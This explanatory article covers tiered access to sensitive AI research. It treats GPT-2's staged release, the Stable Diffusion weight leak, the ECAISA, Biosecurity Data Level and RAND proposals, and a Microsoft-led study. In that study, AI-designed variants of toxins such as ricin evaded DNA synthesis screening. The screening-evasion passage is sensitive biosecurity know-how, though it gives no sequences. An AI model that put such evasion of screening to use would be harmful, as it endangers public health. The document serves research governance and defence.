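# Tiered access to sensitive AI research and who may change a paper's access level

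## What tiered access to research means

Tiered access to research is the practice of releasing a study in parts, so that everyone can read some of it and only approved readers can see the rest. It gives researchers an alternative to publishing all or none of a sensitive study. The practice is new in artificial intelligence, where researchers began to debate it seriously in 2019. They still disagree about who should decide which readers see what, and who may later change that decision.

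In a hypothetical study, a university team tests whether a one-hour course makes hospital staff less likely to fall for fraudulent emails. The team writes a program that collects what a person has posted online and composes an email tailored to that person. The team sends these emails to 4,000 employees who have agreed to take part, and records who clicks. The course halves the number of clicks. Nobody could do harm with that result, and hospitals would like to have it soon. But the dataset holds names, personal details and a record of who is easy to fool, and criminals could use the program for fraud as it is.

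The team can treat these things differently. It can publish the article, with the result and the statistics, for anyone to read. It can let other researchers work with the dataset if they show who they are and promise in writing not to pass it on. It can show the program only to people who build email filters, and look at the matter again in a year. (Even the article may need splitting, because a methods section that lets another team repeat the experiment may also let a fraudster rebuild the program.)

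An artefact is any separable part of a study, such as its text, data or code. In AI research, the artefacts often include a trained model or the prompts that the researchers gave it. Each artefact can have its own access level, which determines who may see it and on what conditions. Raising the level restricts access further, and lowering it opens access. The hospital dataset is under controlled access, which means that only readers who have passed some vetting and accepted conditions can obtain it. The body that holds the dataset and decides on requests is called its custodian.

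Real proposals divide studies similarly. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sort safety claims by how openly authors can share the evidence. It describes a hypothetical paper that makes three claims about one model. The first rests on weapons-related prompts that only a confidential panel would see, the second on a public test set, and the third on monitoring records that no outsider could check.

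The justification for restricting access is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information. He distinguished specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, from a general idea that a capable developer could work out alone, and both of these from drawing attention to something already public. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, adapted the scheme to machine learning by asking whom each kind of release helps. Finished software helps people with almost no technical skill, code, training data and models help people with some skill, and attention helps people who had not thought of the misuse. These differences are a reason to put the fraud program at a higher level than the article and to be careful with the press release.

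### How AI research came to consider the options in between

AI researchers had long shared papers, code and data freely, and most considered this openness necessary for progress. OpenAI publicly broke with this practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that had learnt from 8 million web pages to predict the next word and could continue a text from a short prompt. Alongside the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the 1.5 billion learnt numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run the model.

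OpenAI said it feared that the model could be used to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to gain time for a discussion and promised to return to the subject in six months.

In May OpenAI revised its stance, as MIT Technology Review described it, from withholding the model to "staged release". It would publish larger and larger versions, pausing after each to see what people did with it. It had released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, and followed it with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Selected partners could study the larger models before the public had them. In May OpenAI also published a large sample of text from all four sizes of the model,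 so that anyone could study what the biggest one wrote without being able to run it.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. By then, researchers at Cornell had found that readers rated its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale), and a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

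It is hard to tell whether the staged release of GPT-2 worked. If nobody misused the model, the staging may have prevented it, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and we can't see what would have happened if OpenAI had released it all at once. The restriction also didn't keep the method secret. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had yet published a full-size version. The restriction therefore delayed wider access by some months, during which partners did useful research, and the delay depended partly on other groups also choosing to hold back.

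OpenAI picked its own partners for GPT-2, so the release also left open who ought to run such a process. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors need not fear losing access if they report unflattering findings.

Many prominent researchers had attacked the original decision to withhold the model. One of them, Zachary Lipton, suggested that it was futile or a play for publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to find out what the two camps disagreed about. They started from the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of its principles is to restrict access when misuse is likely to endanger public health or safety, and another is to keep AI research open to all.

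They thought some people value openness for its own sake, but they attributed most of the dispute to different beliefs about facts: how large the risks of misuse are compared with the risks of concentrating power in a few laboratories, whether restriction works when another group may publish the same thing, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Two researchers who care equally about openness can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same paper.

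Whittlestone and Ovadya also divided release into what researchers release, when, and to whom. They pointed out that ordinary practice had never been a simple choice between open and closed. Few laboratories published everything needed to repeat their work, often for commercial or practical reasons. They did not take this as an argument for more secrecy, but it does mean that a scheme of access levels would partly replace existing restrictions that are informal and unexplained.

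### Five questions for any scheme

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, and others have named levels of access. A scheme also needs somebody who can respond when circumstances change after the first decision, so it has to answer five questions.

1. Who sets the first level? Authors know the work best, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect mistakes in both directions: some authors will choose a level too low for the sensitivity of the material, and others one higher than necessary, to escape the burden of public release.

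2. Who may raise it? A level can be right on the day of publication and wrong a year later. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that look innocent separately enable serious misuse together. The authors of the earlier piece may not notice, or may not want to act.

3. Who may lower it? Whoever holds this power decides whether a mistaken restriction ever ends. A company may profit from keeping a method to itself, and Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions around these decisions partly so that laboratories could not use misuse as an excuse for doing so.

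4. What happens in doubt? Reviewers disagree, and evidence about future misuse is usually thin, so the default settles many cases. Under Navaie's proposal a restriction needs five written elements, among them a description of who might misuse the material and how, and a missing element counts against the restriction. Another scheme could just as easily restrict until somebody proves the material safe.

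5. When does somebody review the level? A review date is a date or condition, fixed when the restriction begins, at which someone must reconsider it. Ovadya and Whittlestone list several forms: a fixed day for release, a fresh assessment every two months or so, or a trigger such as another group's publication of the same technique.

OpenAI set GPT-2's access level, only OpenAI could lower it, and the company chose its own release timetable. In August it added that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change the plan. OpenAI could therefore delay the next stage, but it could not take back the versions it had already released.

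### Why raising and lowering are different powers

A restriction is easier to reverse than a release, which is much of the reason it matters who may raise a paper's access level and who may lower it. Once the hospital team posts its program, a thousand strangers may have copied it by the evening, and deleting the original does not remove their copies. Readers cannot unlearn a method either. If the team keeps the program back, it can still post it next month.

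Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that increased access to a technology cannot generally be undone, which they called the "access ratchet." They described a progression in which people with bad intentions first hear of a capability, then turn it into something they can use, and then find that using it benefits them. The further a technology moves through these stages, the harder it becomes to limit misuse. Their example of a technique near the start was Face2Face, a method for changing a person's facial expressions in video. It had existed for three years without anyone building an easy-to-use product on it, and its inventors had not shared their code. Synthetic photographs of faces were much further along. Good ones had been possible for over a year before websites let anyone generate them instantly, including people setting up fake accounts.

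The case for caution can hold even if disaster is unlikely, provided that publishing is harder to reverse than waiting. Some made-up figures show how. Suppose that publishing the fraud program would do 1 unit of good a month by helping people build filters, but that there is a 1 in 20 chance it would do 200 units of net harm. Suppose also that six months of testing would show whether it is harmful. Waiting then avoids an expected 10 units of harm (200 × 1/20) and gives up an expected 5.7 units of good (6 × 19/20), so the team should wait. If it could recall every copy, and the harm took longer than six months to arrive, it would do better to publish now and withdraw the program if the tests went badly.

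The answer changes if there is an even chance that criminals will write such a program anyway, because waiting then saves at most 5 units and still loses 5.7. It also changes if nobody tests anything during the wait, because the loss is the same and nobody learns anything. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the restriction keeps the material from people who would misuse it and somebody uses the time to learn something or prepare a defence.

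Delaying publication can also cause irreversible harm. An employee who loses her savings to a fraud that a better filter would have caught does not get them back when the team publishes a year later. Bostrom, who wrote the standard catalogue of ways in which knowledge can do harm, held that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so. He added that policies restricting information have often served special interests. GPT-2 is a small example of how delay can hinder defenders. OpenAI found that programs for detecting machine-written text became more accurate and robust when trained on the output of larger models, and it cited help with detection as a reason for finally publishing the full model. The sample texts from May had met part of that need, but outside researchers could not generate their own.

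A restriction will be lifted later only if somebody has kept the files, has the authority to release them and wants to do so. A one-way rule, which lets a party change a paper's access level in one direction but not the other, can take away that authority.

Raising a paper's access level after copies have spread achieves much less than raising it before. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which left little for the remaining stages of the plan to control. A late restriction can even make things worse because, as Bostrom warned, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable.

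Some late restrictions are still useful. Bostrom also thought that giving a public idea more publicity can do harm, and people who cannot write software depend on finding a working copy. If the hospital team takes its program down after a day, when forty people have downloaded it, the team may keep it from most of those who would have used it for fraud. Taking it down after two years, when a dozen other sites have copies, would mainly inconvenience researchers who ask for permission.

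## How access levels are defined and assigned

Restricting a study late achieves so little that its starting access level matters a great deal. Two proposals from 2026 set that level in opposite ways. Navaie has a committee choose among four forms of release for each study. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort biological data by what an AI model could learn from it and attach fixed conditions to each class. A committee can deal with a hazard that nobody foresaw, but two committees may treat the same material differently. Fixed classes avoid this inconsistency but cover only material that somebody has thought to list.

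### Four forms of release

Navaie's proposal is a code of conduct for AI safety research, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Authors who follow it publish everything that others need to check a claim, unless they document a reason not to. Navaie arranges the options in a "disclosure ladder":

- **L0, public.** The authors publish their code, their data (as far as the law allows), the programs that produced the test results, and a summary of what remains uncertain.
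- **L1, public with redactions.** They publish the same material but cut out prompts, model weights or details of attacks that would make a reader more capable of harm.
- **L2, controlled access.** They share the sensitive artefacts with vetted outsiders, such as people who want to replicate the result, on agreed terms.
- **L3, delayed release.** They announce that the material exists and why they are holding it back, and release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

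Tiered access is meant to let outsiders check a claim without giving them the means to do harm. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but withhold the drug's recipe. A study with restrictions can still earn the top transparency score if its authors list what they withhold, explain why, describe how others can get access and state when they will reconsider.

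Vishwarupe and colleagues would make restriction less attractive to authors. Under their proposal, authors who cannot show the evidence for a claim even to a confidential panel could mention the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

In the hypothetical study of fraudulent emails, the team would probably put the article at L0, and the dataset and program at L2. If some paragraphs in the methods section revealed too much, the team could cut them and publish the article at L1.

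### What a "higher" level restricts

L1 limits the content, L2 limits the audience and L3 limits the time. These limits can vary independently, so a higher number does not necessarily mean a more restrictive level.

Suppose the hospital team publishes its program at L1, with the part that collects personal details withheld from everyone. It then moves to L2 by giving that part to five companies that build email filters, while leaving the L1 version online. The number has gone up, but in any ordinary sense the team has lowered the level, because five companies have gained access and nobody has lost it.

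A move from L2 to L3 is harder to describe because it would first reduce access and then widen it. The team would take the program back from the five companies, as far as it could, and promise to publish it for everyone in a year.

The direction of the numbering matters once a rule fixes who may raise a level and who may lower it. Here a higher number means wider access, so a university that could only raise levels could still schedule a full release by moving the program to L3. If the team could only lower levels, it might be unable to let in the five companies, because that would require a higher number.

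Comparing who can see what on each date, before and after a change, helps show whether the change raises or lowers the access level. It raises the level if somebody loses access on some date and nobody gains any, and lowers it if somebody gains access and nobody loses any. The move from L2 to L3 both adds and removes access, so a sensible rule would require the consent of whoever may raise the level and whoever may lower it. The program's record would then hold three settings instead of one number: what is shared (the whole program), with whom (five named companies), and until when (a review next July).

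ECAISA already partly does this, because Navaie requires a date or condition for reconsidering every restriction at L1, L2 and L3. At L3, the authors also say that they expect to release the material, but they may tie the release to a condition instead of a date, and that condition may never be met.

Authors cannot hide the existence of the material at any of the four levels. This doesn't matter for the fraud program, which the article mentions anyway, but when the idea itself is hazardous, a capable reader could learn from the announcement what to try.

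### Who decides under ECAISA, and who can object

Navaie wants a committee to approve each restriction. It would include at least the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. The requirements become stricter as more depends on the research. If authors claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, the committee must include a named external reviewer. If a claim will justify deploying a system, a standing body must decide and keep minutes, much as ethics boards do for experiments on people.

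For lesser claims, a company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team where the relevant knowledge is proprietary. The safety reviewer must be independent of the study, but Navaie doesn't say they must be independent of the employer, so in these cases all the members could work for the company that wants the restriction. Vishwarupe and colleagues are stricter about their own panel. They exclude anyone who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years or has recently had a funding relationship with the authors' organisation.

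The committee must complete and sign a form with five parts. For the fraud program it might contain the following:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale: fraudsters with little technical skill could send tailored emails to thousands of people a day.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect: such fraud already pays, and some victims would lose their savings.
3. Whether a milder measure would work: the team could cut out the part that collects personal details, but a competent programmer could replace it in a week.
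4. The access level: L2.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering it: in twelve months, or sooner if common email filters learn to catch most of the program's output.

Navaie counts a missing part against the restriction, so a team cannot restrict its work out of vague unease or without saying when it will review the decision.

The rule fits badly with Navaie's aim of protecting legitimate trade secrets through the same access levels. A company whose secret could not harm anyone cannot truthfully fill in the first part of the form. It would have to give up the restriction or invent a threat, and Navaie introduced the procedure partly to stop authors from using invented threats as an excuse for secrecy.

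Navaie also doesn't say what happens to the material while a form is incomplete. The safer default would be for the hospital team to withhold its program until it corrects the form.

Once a restriction begins, a public log records the level, the kinds of artefact withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed, which also appear in the publication. Navaie expects people to reason more carefully when their reputations are at stake, and critics will know whom to argue with. But nobody has to sign for a release, so a cautious member puts her name to a decision that others may attack, while no such record is kept for a careless author who publishes everything.

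Other people can challenge a restriction through a public channel on the grounds that it is too broad, that the threat described does not support it, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction is still in place after its review date. A challenge triggers a second review by what Navaie calls "a fresh committee", but only half of its members have to be new. On a committee of four, two members may have taken part in the original decision, and Navaie doesn't say how the committee votes or what happens in a tie. If the minimum membership applies again, the lead researcher has to sit on the second committee as well. On a committee of three, the two new members could outvote her if a majority decides.

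These grounds can be used to challenge a restriction but not a release. A critic who thought L1 too open could at most complain about the committee's independence and hope that the next committee would be stricter. If the hospital team posted its program at L0, it would never go before a committee, fill in a form or sign a log.

This makes some sense given Navaie's concern about verification. Navaie coded ten papers in a pilot and found no independent verification of a central claim in any of them, and unexplained secrecy would make verification even harder. But nobody can undo a mistaken release. A reader who reported the danger on the public errors page would also show fraudsters which program to download.

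Vishwarupe and colleagues leave a similar gap. They warn that authors may choose too open a tier, but they describe only one change of tier, a downgrade when the panel finds that material is not sensitive enough for controlled access. A private address for objections and a short pause before publication would take little effort and fill part of the gap in both proposals.

### Levels that follow from the data

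Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an AI model's abilities depend closely on its training data, so restricting the most dangerous data would limit what other people's models can learn.

Their evidence comes from models trained on biological sequences. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did poorly on similar tests after its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). When some of the paper's authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 would escape immunity.

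From this they derive five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The safeguards accumulate, so that BDL-3 includes most of what BDL-1 and BDL-2 require.

| Level | What it contains | Condition for access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other data, which is the vast majority | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Logs of use and stated purpose, limits on download speed, alerts for unusual behaviour |
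| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the intended use | A secure research environment, decoy records, checks on how a user types |
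| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the known natural virus, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, a record of where data came from |

The BDL names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. "Higher" has a much clearer meaning on the BDL scale than on ECAISA's, because each step adds conditions for the reader. BDL-1 through BDL-4 would all count as controlled access (L2) on ECAISA's scale.

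At the top two levels, readers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their analysis program to the data, which would stay on a locked-down system, and could take away only results that pass a check. OpenSAFELY already handles health data in England this way, though Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such systems have not been proven for large AI training runs. Some other safeguards are less ready. Hidden marks may not survive edits to the data, and it may be impossible to mask data durably from the researchers who work with it.

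Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board. The Board would write rules that bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants, and would itself review the most worrying kinds of experiment. The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists and committees could appeal to an independent body.

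The committee checks whether the researcher's classification is too high or too low, whereas ECAISA's committee cannot catch a level that is too low when authors ask for no restriction. The check for low levels may be needed. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees reward open code and openly released models and mostly give no credit for managed access. If promotion committees treat data the same way, the researcher who makes the first classification has a career reason to choose a low level. Under the proposal, an outsider who thinks the committee approved too low a level cannot appeal.

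Bloomfield and colleagues designed these procedures with past failures in mind. They note that committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists have found some of the decisions arbitrary. They also criticise US rules that require scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because the phrase leaves too much to local judgement. Yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels. BDL-1, for example, contains data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain patterns. They leave it to the Board to replace such wording with lists of viral families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, a researcher could not classify a borderline dataset with much confidence.

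The proposed rules cover only new data. Bloomfield and colleagues don't argue for this limit at length, but they want to govern dangerous datasets before AI developers can generally obtain them, and it is too late to do that for sequences that have been public for years. One drawback is that the rules would not cover the viral sequences that improved Evo 2, because those already existed. The rules could restrict data from future experiments, especially those that link a virus's genes to how it behaves.

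Whether that would be enough depends on an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues call uncertain, which is that a model can't work out from a genome alone how a virus will spread. This is why they rank data about behaviour above plain sequences. But several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If larger models can generalise further, BDL-1 data could give them abilities that the scheme reserves for BDL-4, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise it.

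They also want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, since rapid sharing can save lives. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* calls the conflict between speed and control in an outbreak "a genuine tension". Restoring the restrictions afterwards would achieve little.

The hospital study falls outside this scheme because none of its data concern pathogens. But if the team asks what a model could learn from each artefact, it may rank the dataset above the program, which had looked like the obvious danger. If the dataset also keeps the text of each email, it shows which wording worked on which kind of person, and somebody could use it to train a much more persuasive program. The team would have to think about this before sending the first email, when it could still decide not to store the texts or the names.

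The scheme would serve the hospital team less well in other ways. It classifies data, not code, so the program would have no access level. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard content. If the dataset were classed as high-hazard, a company could train an email filter on it inside the secure environment but could not export the filter.

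### Assessing a study before, during and after the work

In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose classifying a study at several points. Before the study starts, a researcher has to guess what it will find, and by publication she can no longer change what she collected. The framework is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They wrote it for the Meselson Center, a group at the research organisation RAND that studies biological threats.

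While writing the proposal, the lead researcher fills in Part I, which has ten questions and takes under half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover, create or amplify an information hazard. If she answers "no", she can skip the follow-up questions about the hazard. Otherwise she describes the possible harm, who might cause it, how severe it would be, and what benefits would be lost if the work stopped or stayed secret.

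Part II has sixteen questions and takes about an hour. The team completes it within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. Before publication, the team repeats both parts, and managers compare the new answers with the earlier ones to catch unexpected hazards.

The team also scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. Atanda and colleagues list four:

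- publish everything
- publish without the dangerous parts, such as methods or sensitive data
- share the results only with people who need to know them
- do not do the research

In their worked example, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 may be published without its methods or sensitive data. The hospital team might reach the same scores once its program worked, and would then publish the article but withhold the program and dataset. If the team later found that the emails fooled even staff who had taken the course, it could raise the scores at the final assessment.

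Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid alone. It can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box, although the expected harm differs by a factor of a hundred, so they advise special care with unlikely but severe events. The consequence score also has a weakness, because it draws on questions that may be beyond a researcher's expertise. These cover how well anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it, and the authors accept "I don't know" as an answer. Managers are supposed to examine those answers more closely.

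Managers also make the final decision. They can consult a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises, and Atanda and colleagues provide no appeal for outsiders. The restrictions cover content and audience, with no date for reconsidering them. The last assessment takes place before publication, so no one at the centre is responsible for noticing if someone else's later paper makes the study more dangerous.

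## A restricted study in practice: AI protein design and DNA screening

Navaie's disclosure ladder and the Biosecurity Data Levels are still proposals, but an AI study published in *Science* on 2 October 2025 already has access levels, and readers must apply for the restricted material. The researchers, led by a group at Microsoft, published the article in the journal and gave the more dangerous data and code to a nonprofit, which decides who may have them.

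### What the study found

A biologist who wants to test a new protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. The company checks who the customer is and runs the order through screening software, which looks for sequences resembling those of known toxins and pathogens. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at one such company, Twist Bioscience, explained in a Microsoft Research podcast that the weakness of this method is that it relies on resemblance to natural sequences, when AI tools can now design proteins that have never existed in nature.

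Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, took up the problem in 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could "paraphrase" a toxic protein, so that it kept its structure but no longer triggered the screening software. They designed thousands of variants of the poison ricin on a computer. Twist and another large DNA company, Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test the designs, which got past both companies' screening.

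The full study was much larger. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, a report on the website of an Alabama radio station, the team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. It then turned to four developers of screening software. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the result before any fix was that hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences went unflagged. After the developers updated their software, each version missed a few percent. (One of these figures is a count and the other a percentage, so they don't show how large the improvement was.)

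Nobody made any of these proteins. The team used software to predict how they would fold, and a protein that folds correctly on a computer may still do nothing in a cell. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes that encode proteins of concern* that many of the variants might be impossible to make, or too difficult to make in sufficient quantities, and noted that the team acknowledges this. WBHM reported that Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. The study shows that screening software can miss AI-written sequences, but how many of those sequences could poison anyone is unknown and may remain so.

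### Who knew before publication

Horvitz and Wittmann treated their discovery like a "zero-day", a software flaw that the program's makers do not yet know about. Computer-security researchers who find one tell the makers privately and say nothing publicly until it is fixed. Horvitz and Wittmann showed their first paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. They then spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to find weaknesses and write fixes.

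Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts how the team decided whom to tell. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fixes at the research company RTX BBN Technologies, was among those who raised the question. The team reasoned that they could tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because secrecy would hardly hold such a person back. People without those tools or that skill might learn something they could not have worked out alone.

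This test sorts readers by what they can already do, not by what they intend, so a skilled biochemist who wanted to cause harm would pass. That may not matter much when a team chooses collaborators from people it knows, but the test would be a poor way to screen strangers.

The team later widened access in steps. It posted a preprint in December 2024, and the *Science* article followed ten months later. Horvitz says in the Microsoft Research podcast that the first paper on ricin is now in the article's appendix, so the team has extended access to at least one artefact from a few trusted contacts to the journal's readers. The team says it held back public disclosure until protective measures were in place and widely adopted, a condition that others can check. The conditions for releasing the remaining material are much less clear.

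### What happens when somebody asks for the data

The researchers also had to decide how much to publish once the fixes were out. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The researchers settled on tiered access, which Horvitz describes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

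Suppose that a small company in Nairobi has written its own screening software. It took no part in the study and wants to know how many of the variants its program would miss. It can read the article, but to get the sequences it has to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the nonprofit that acts as custodian. The company states who it is, what institution it belongs to and how it intends to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. If the committee approves, the company must sign an agreement written for its case, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before it receives any material.

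The tier determines what an applicant receives. The study sorts its data and code by potential hazard, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data above them, and critical software at the top. This order makes sense here because a dataset contains a fixed number of sequences, which developers can update their screening software to detect, while a program that generates sequences can always produce more. The Nairobi company needs only the sequences, so its agreement could leave the software out. In the hypothetical hospital study, the program that writes fraudulent emails would belong at the top for the same reason.

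Storing files and vetting applicants costs money for as long as the restriction lasts. The authors gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this work permanently, so it doesn't have to charge the Nairobi company a fee or find a new grant every few years. They took the idea from a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford that is meant to continue for the life of the university. Microsoft does not give the amount. Horvitz hopes other fields will use the arrangement as a template, but few research teams could afford to endow a custodian, and the hospital team certainly couldn't do it for one program. Sharing a custodian among many studies might make it affordable.

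WBHM reported that Horvitz called this the first use of such a model to manage hazardous information in a scientific publication. In writing, he makes the narrower claim that, as far as he and his coauthors know, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for this purpose before. That is easier to accept, because custodians of health and genetic data have long vetted the people who want to see it, though mainly to protect the people the data describes.

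Other scientists have simply left hazardous details out of their papers. A few years earlier, a team asked an AI tool for molecules with the properties of nerve agents and got 40,000 of them in under six hours. The team published a warning and withheld the structures. No one built a channel like IBBIS's for the two disputed papers on H5N1 bird flu more than a decade ago, either.

### How independent the custodian is

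Devex's *New firm to fight biosecurity threats* describes the launch of IBBIS, a young Geneva-based organisation, at the Munich Security Conference. Its purpose is to prevent harm from the accidental or deliberate misuse of biotechnology. Philanthropic donors covered its initial operating costs, with help from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington. IBBIS began with DNA screening, and NTI said IBBIS might later work with publishers on research that could be misused. IBBIS took up that work with the *Science* study.

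AIChE calls IBBIS "a neutral third party". It is surely more neutral than Microsoft, which would otherwise have decided who could check its own researchers' work. But IBBIS's technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is one of the paper's authors, and the people whose material IBBIS guards provided the endowment. A scientist who wanted to use the data to show that the paper was wrong would have to request it from an author's employer.

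The panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would exclude anyone with a recent tie of this kind. IBBIS may have a similar rule, and Alexanian may have no part in decisions on requests. Microsoft describes the committee as expert but does not name its members or explain who appoints them.

It helps if the custodian knows the work from the inside. The custodian has to judge whether a request makes scientific sense and whether the applicant needs the software or only a list of sequences, and few people outside the project could do that well. A committee could keep this expertise and be more independent if the authors' colleagues advised it but did not vote.

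### Who may change a tier

Microsoft says that the arrangement provides for opening the material when the risks subside, but doesn't say who decides that they have. The authors, IBBIS, its committee or the editors of *Science* could plausibly decide, but in his account Horvitz doesn't give that power to any of them. He also doesn't mention a way to raise a tier if an artefact turns out to be more dangerous than the authors thought. The most prominent working example of tiered access in AI research therefore has no published procedure for changing access levels, although it has one for admitting readers.

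The contract with IBBIS may privately settle who can change a paper's tier, but a scientist who thinks a tier is too strict or too lax has no obvious person to write to.

The phrase "when risks subside" is also hard to apply. It could mean when the updated software, which still misses a few percent of the variants, catches nearly all of them. The withheld program could still be dangerous then, because better AI tools could design variants that get past the newer software too. Showing that the designs don't work, and so were never a threat, would require making them, which Casadevall thought the treaties might forbid. If they do, the restriction could last indefinitely because nobody could lawfully collect the evidence that would end it.

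Microsoft's account mentions no review date, which would at least force somebody to look again.

IBBIS can change access without changing the tiers. Its committee could raise the sequences' access level in practice by refusing every request, or lower it by approving nearly everyone, though each reader would still have to sign an agreement. Refusals affect only new readers. Control over copies already handed out depends on the agreements, and Microsoft mentions confidentiality but not whether a reader must return or delete the files if IBBIS asks. If IBBIS could recall the files, a late restriction would be far more effective here than it was for Stable Diffusion, whose weights had leaked to people who hadn't agreed to any terms.

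Outsiders could detect a drift of this kind if IBBIS published how many requests it receives, approves and refuses. A year after the article appeared, nobody seems to have published these figures, which would reveal nothing dangerous and would help to show whether the system works. Ten approvals out of twelve requests would suggest that it works roughly as promised. No requests at all might mean that scientists don't need the data, or that the form puts them off.

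No later study seems to have used the same arrangement either. The closest equivalent is a procedure that applies before publication. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes data-sharing agreements for handling flaws in screening software, modelled on ordinary practice in computer security. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of the sequences such software should catch, drafted the agreements.

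These tools tend to share flaws, so a sequence that gets past one product may well get past its competitors, and a researcher who warns only one company leaves the others exposed. The consortium's members have taken part in coordinated responses to the Microsoft-led study and at least one other, and they are now setting up a standing working group. The group would make it easier to decide whom to tell about the next flaw, but it doesn't settle what should happen to the data once the flaw has a fix and the researchers want to publish.

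### Objections to the arrangement

Alfonso Valencia, who directs life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, doubts the approach. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity in light of the possibility* (2025), he noted that the researchers had withheld their software so that nobody could use it to develop countermeasures, and he took this as further evidence that such defences are weak. His objection holds if a fix only works while attackers can't study it, and the few percent that still get through suggest that he is at least partly right.

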